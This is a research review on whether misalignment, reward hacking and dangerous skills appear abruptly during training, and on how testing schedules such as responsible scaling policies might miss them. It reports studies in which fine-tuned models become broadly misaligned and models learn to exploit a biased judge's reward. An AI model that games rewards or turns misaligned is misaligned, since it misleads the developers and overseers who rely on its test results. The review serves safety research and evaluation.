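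Abruptness matters more inside the company developing a model, because staff may use the model long before its release, someone may steal the weights, and safeguards may take longer to build than a sudden gain allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), draws a related distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model and how well they can see inside it.

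### Misalignment that arrives late in fine-tuning

The most direct evidence of abrupt change concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In June 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay frozen. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch reported in August 2025 that behaviour changes substantially later than the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) peaks, which would make the peak an early warning.

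Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) add in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in Arnold and Lörch's analysis, and that it deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona. To look for the same order in larger models, they fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and trained a twin of each on secure code. At frequent checkpoints, they had both twins complete 240 neutral sentence openings and compared the completions, which another model scored from 0 to 10 for alignment.

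Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. In the seven runs that the paper analyses for early stopping, the last checkpoint without a significant difference between the twins came at very different times:

| Model | Seed | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
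| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |

In the first of these runs, the gap between the twins stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply to about 3 points by the end. The score is an average on a continuous scale, so the jump did not come from a pass/fail threshold. But calling a checkpoint "safe" means only that 720 completions from each twin showed no significant difference, and a larger sample might have revealed a difference earlier in training.

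Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early, which on average kept 93% of the task learning. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible if misalignment emerges while the model learns the last few per cent of the task, but then developers who need that part can't stop early without losing it. Early stopping also requires tests every few steps and, in Schreiber and Goldstein's design, a second model for comparison.

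### A failed search for the warning signs

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce both the effect and the warning signs. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the reverse order. During training, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

Misalignment did appear, and it rose quickly when training on risky advice began, but the recovery was fragile. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and even prevent it from returning during the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. The title therefore overstates the result, and they say themselves that their findings do not imply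 that the effect is absent.

Rao and colleagues base their case against the earlier signatures on two measurements. One follows Turner and colleagues in tracking the direction of the adapter's weights. It computes the cosine similarity between the movement from step t to five steps later and the movement from step t to five steps earlier. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a turn shows up as a peak. Rao and colleagues saw one clear peak, near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. The mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison they cite uses the direction of a rank-1 adapter but misalignment rates from a run with much larger adapters.

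The gradient norm did worse as a warning. Apart from one spike near step 200 that Rao and colleagues call spurious, it jumped when they switched the training data, including the switch from risky to sound advice. Because it also jumps when a model is about to improve, a developer can use it to detect a change, but not to determine whether the change is dangerous.

The way researchers measure misalignment can also make its onset look more abrupt. Rao and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A steady decline in alignment scores could therefore look like a jump in the misalignment rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the reported rate also depends on the choice of questions and judge, and that models with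 nearly equal rates can misbehave in different ways.

Developers can partly predict which prompts will draw harmful answers after fine-tuning, even if they can't predict when the behaviour will emerge. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's hidden states. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the data, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. A developer could use such distances to decide which questions to test, but not when to test them.

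### Onsets of reward hacking

A careful developer would avoid the laboratory set-up of fine-tuning on harmful data, but would still use reinforcement learning. The main result on reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model which learned reward hacking in the company's production training environments also became misaligned more broadly. Its scores on tests of misalignment worsened sharply at about the point when it learned to hack. The researchers had first taught the model about reward hacks, so the study shows what can follow from hacking but not how often a model would start hacking by itself.

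If hacking brings other problems with it, the moment when it starts is worth measuring. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting in which they could do so. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores answers against written criteria. They planted a known bias in the judge:

training reward = honest score + 0.5 × bonus

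where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a certain irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The onset is the first step at which two smoothed quantities both pass a threshold, the gap between the training reward and the honest score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Wang and colleagues calculated it for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

A 4-billion-parameter model started reward hacking in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, at training steps ranging from 68 to 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare for it to find in the time available.

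Onsets can be gradual or fast in the same model under the same training method. Wang and colleagues describe the onset as gradual, so they give each one as a range. But in four of the six runs, the earliest and latest of the 12 estimates were less than 15 steps apart, so the curves must have crossed the whole band of thresholds quickly. In one run, the gap was 142 steps.

The timing of hacking also had a plausible precursor. During the first 60 steps, before any hacking, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the rewarded feature was associated with good answers. Hacking tended to start sooner when the association was stronger, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 between strength and start time across the six runs. This is a retrospective analysis of only six runs, not a forecast, but the measurement can be made without knowing anything about the finished model, so others could test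 it in advance. A developer would first have to know which bias to look for.

### Cyber and biological skills

There is little public evidence on how dangerous abilities themselves develop during training. No one appears to have published a curve of a cyber or biological skill across a frontier model's checkpoints. Companies report test results for finished models, and most open models with many checkpoints are too weak for the tests to be informative.

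Indirect evidence suggests that some dangerous capabilities may emerge gradually and others abruptly. A model's average score on a broad body of knowledge such as biology should rise smoothly, because averaging hides sudden gains in single facts and techniques. But the success rate of an attack that needs many steps can jump while each step improves steadily, like the all-correct scores described earlier.

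That jump is a real change for safety purposes because an attack, like the test, succeeds only if every step works. Schaeffer and colleagues would call the jump an artefact of the score, but their criticism also suggests a way to anticipate it. Evaluators can see it coming if they test the steps separately instead of testing only the whole task.

Reinforcement learning provides the best reason to expect real jumps in ability, such as the one Sun and colleagues saw on the Manufactoria problems. Developers use the same general method to train models on cybersecurity-relevant skills such as coding. It is not publicly known whether a cyber skill has ever jumped this way inside a company.

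There is stronger evidence that a model's biological knowledge depends on its pretraining data. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to restore through later fine-tuning. Filtering the data lets a developer prevent a skill without knowing when it would have appeared.

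### How often developers test

Anthropic's policy best shows how developers have dealt with the second premise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Such a commitment only works with a margin, which the policy set as a "buffer" of six times more scaling, along with tests every three months.

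The buffer proved hard to use. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that would not hold if they emerged abruptly. In the same update, the company lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

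A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The version in force since July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. These deadlines depend on the calendar and on how the company uses a model, not on the amount of training. The 30 days also start only when the company makes that determination, so a change that nobody has noticed doesn't trigger the analysis.

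Anthropic no longer assumes that progress will be smooth. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Other developers also once tied testing to fixed multiples of compute. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies replaced these numbers with less specific commitments in 2025. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers choose their own trigger points for lighter tests during development, which they can define by time, compute or stage of training. It calls for a safety margin but does not specify its size.

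A margin can also come from a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In an assessment dated a day earlier, the company had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. When timing is uncertain, it is sensible to declare a threshold met before any single model has clearly crossed it. This works for a broad trend such as the pace of research, but would be much harder for a narrow skill with no visible trend.

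### A transition between two tests

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to tokens, so cumulative training compute doubled during the transition. A developer who tested at 1 and 6 billion tokens would find no induction heads in the first test and fully formed ones in the second.

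More generally, suppose that a developer tests each time compute has grown by a factor F, and that compute grows by a factor r during the transition. If the timing of the tests is unrelated to that of the transition, the chance that at least one test falls inside it is

ln r / ln F

or 1 if r is at least as large as F. The same formula gives the chance of catching a precursor. In Howe's small transformers, the warning sign typically appeared 84% of the way to the skill, so compute grew only 1.19-fold between the two.

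| Tests at every | Chance of a test during the transition (r = 2) | Chance of a test between warning and skill (r = 1.19) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold increase | 100% | 25% |
| 4-fold increase | 50% | 13% |
| 6-fold increase | 39% | 10% |

On a sixfold schedule, evaluators would usually not see even a perfectly reliable precursor of this type until the model already had the skill. Calendar-based schedules are even coarser. If a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the 2.5 billion tokens of the induction-head window would take about 22 minutes.

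Developers do not need to watch a transition as it happens, however, because the next test will find the new ability. If they test each time training compute grows sixfold, the ability can go undetected until the model has used up to six times as much compute as when it appeared. The previous test would have shown a score approaching the threshold if progress were gradual, but it might have shown no sign of an abrupt change, and developers would then need another source of safety margin. A single test can also mislead by detecting an ability that fades later in training.

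Induction heads are a simple skill that forms in the first few per cent of training. A complex skill might take much longer to develop, in which case tests at every doubling might be enough.

### The case for studying development

If full tests are too slow and expensive to run at every checkpoint, developers could take quicker, cheaper measurements between tests. This is one attraction of developmental interpretability, a research programme that Hoogland and colleagues proposed in 2023 and that the research organization Timaeus pursues. Its central claim is that measurable changes during training, such as changes in the local learning coefficient, reveal things about a model that its final state does not. For instance, two models with the same loss may have learned different solutions, and one of them may behave badly in situations that nobody has tested.

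Barez and colleagues distinguish this programme, which mainly aims to explain how models develop, from a related one that aims to predict and control that development. The second aim matters more for safety, and it has some early results. One statistical model predicts future reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82 from measurements taken during training, such as how far a model has drifted from its starting point. It ranks a case that goes on to hack above one that doesn't 82% of the time. Internal features linked to emergent misalignment have sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did. Simulations such as SimHack forecast when hacking will take over.

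Supporters can also argue that some problems are easier to prevent than to repair. Deep Ignorance is the clearest example, although it required knowledge of the data, not of any stage or transition. Changing the data can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorize the personal information that remained.

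The main weakness is that almost all of the evidence is retrospective. According to Barez and colleagues, no one has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Rao and colleagues could not reproduce some signatures, and others may also fail when someone tests them on new runs.

### The case for better elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A test that does this poorly can miss an ability that a model has had for months, so critics of the focus on pretraining can argue that poor elicitation hides more danger than any jump between checkpoints. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

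*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a more demanding test, using gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers took a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger model and used reinforcement learning, a web browser and expert data to raise its biological abilities as high as they could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it still did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk for biology or cybersecurity. The gpt-oss models also performed about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, despite seeing half as much biology-related text in pretraining. This fits the view that later training matters more than pretraining, but it is weak evidence, since the models may differ in many other ways.

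Wide use raises a separate problem, because a model that misbehaves once in a million answers will probably pass every test and then misbehave every day in public use. Barez and colleagues describe a method that extrapolates from the worst results in a small sample of queries to samples up to a thousand times larger. Studying training checkpoints would not address this risk, because the model itself does not change between testing and public use.

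For misuse, present evidence supports elicitation more strongly than watching for abrupt change during training. Developers already have methods to check for misuse at release, and failures of elicitation are easier to document than dangerous jumps in pretraining. The case for elicitation is weaker for dispositions, because misalignment and reward hacking have both appeared within short stretches of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a model that behaves well in tests may be harder to judge from its answers alone. Developers who want to watch for abrupt change should therefore start with these later phases, where runs are short enough to test often.

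The two approaches also work together. Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints had equal test scores, but training each one briefly before testing it revealed a difference. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result across model sizes. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models, and researchers can use the size of this shift to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability without fine-tuning. If developers test models each time training compute increases fourfold, these predictions would cover the whole gap between tests, but only for abilities that someone has already thought to train and test.
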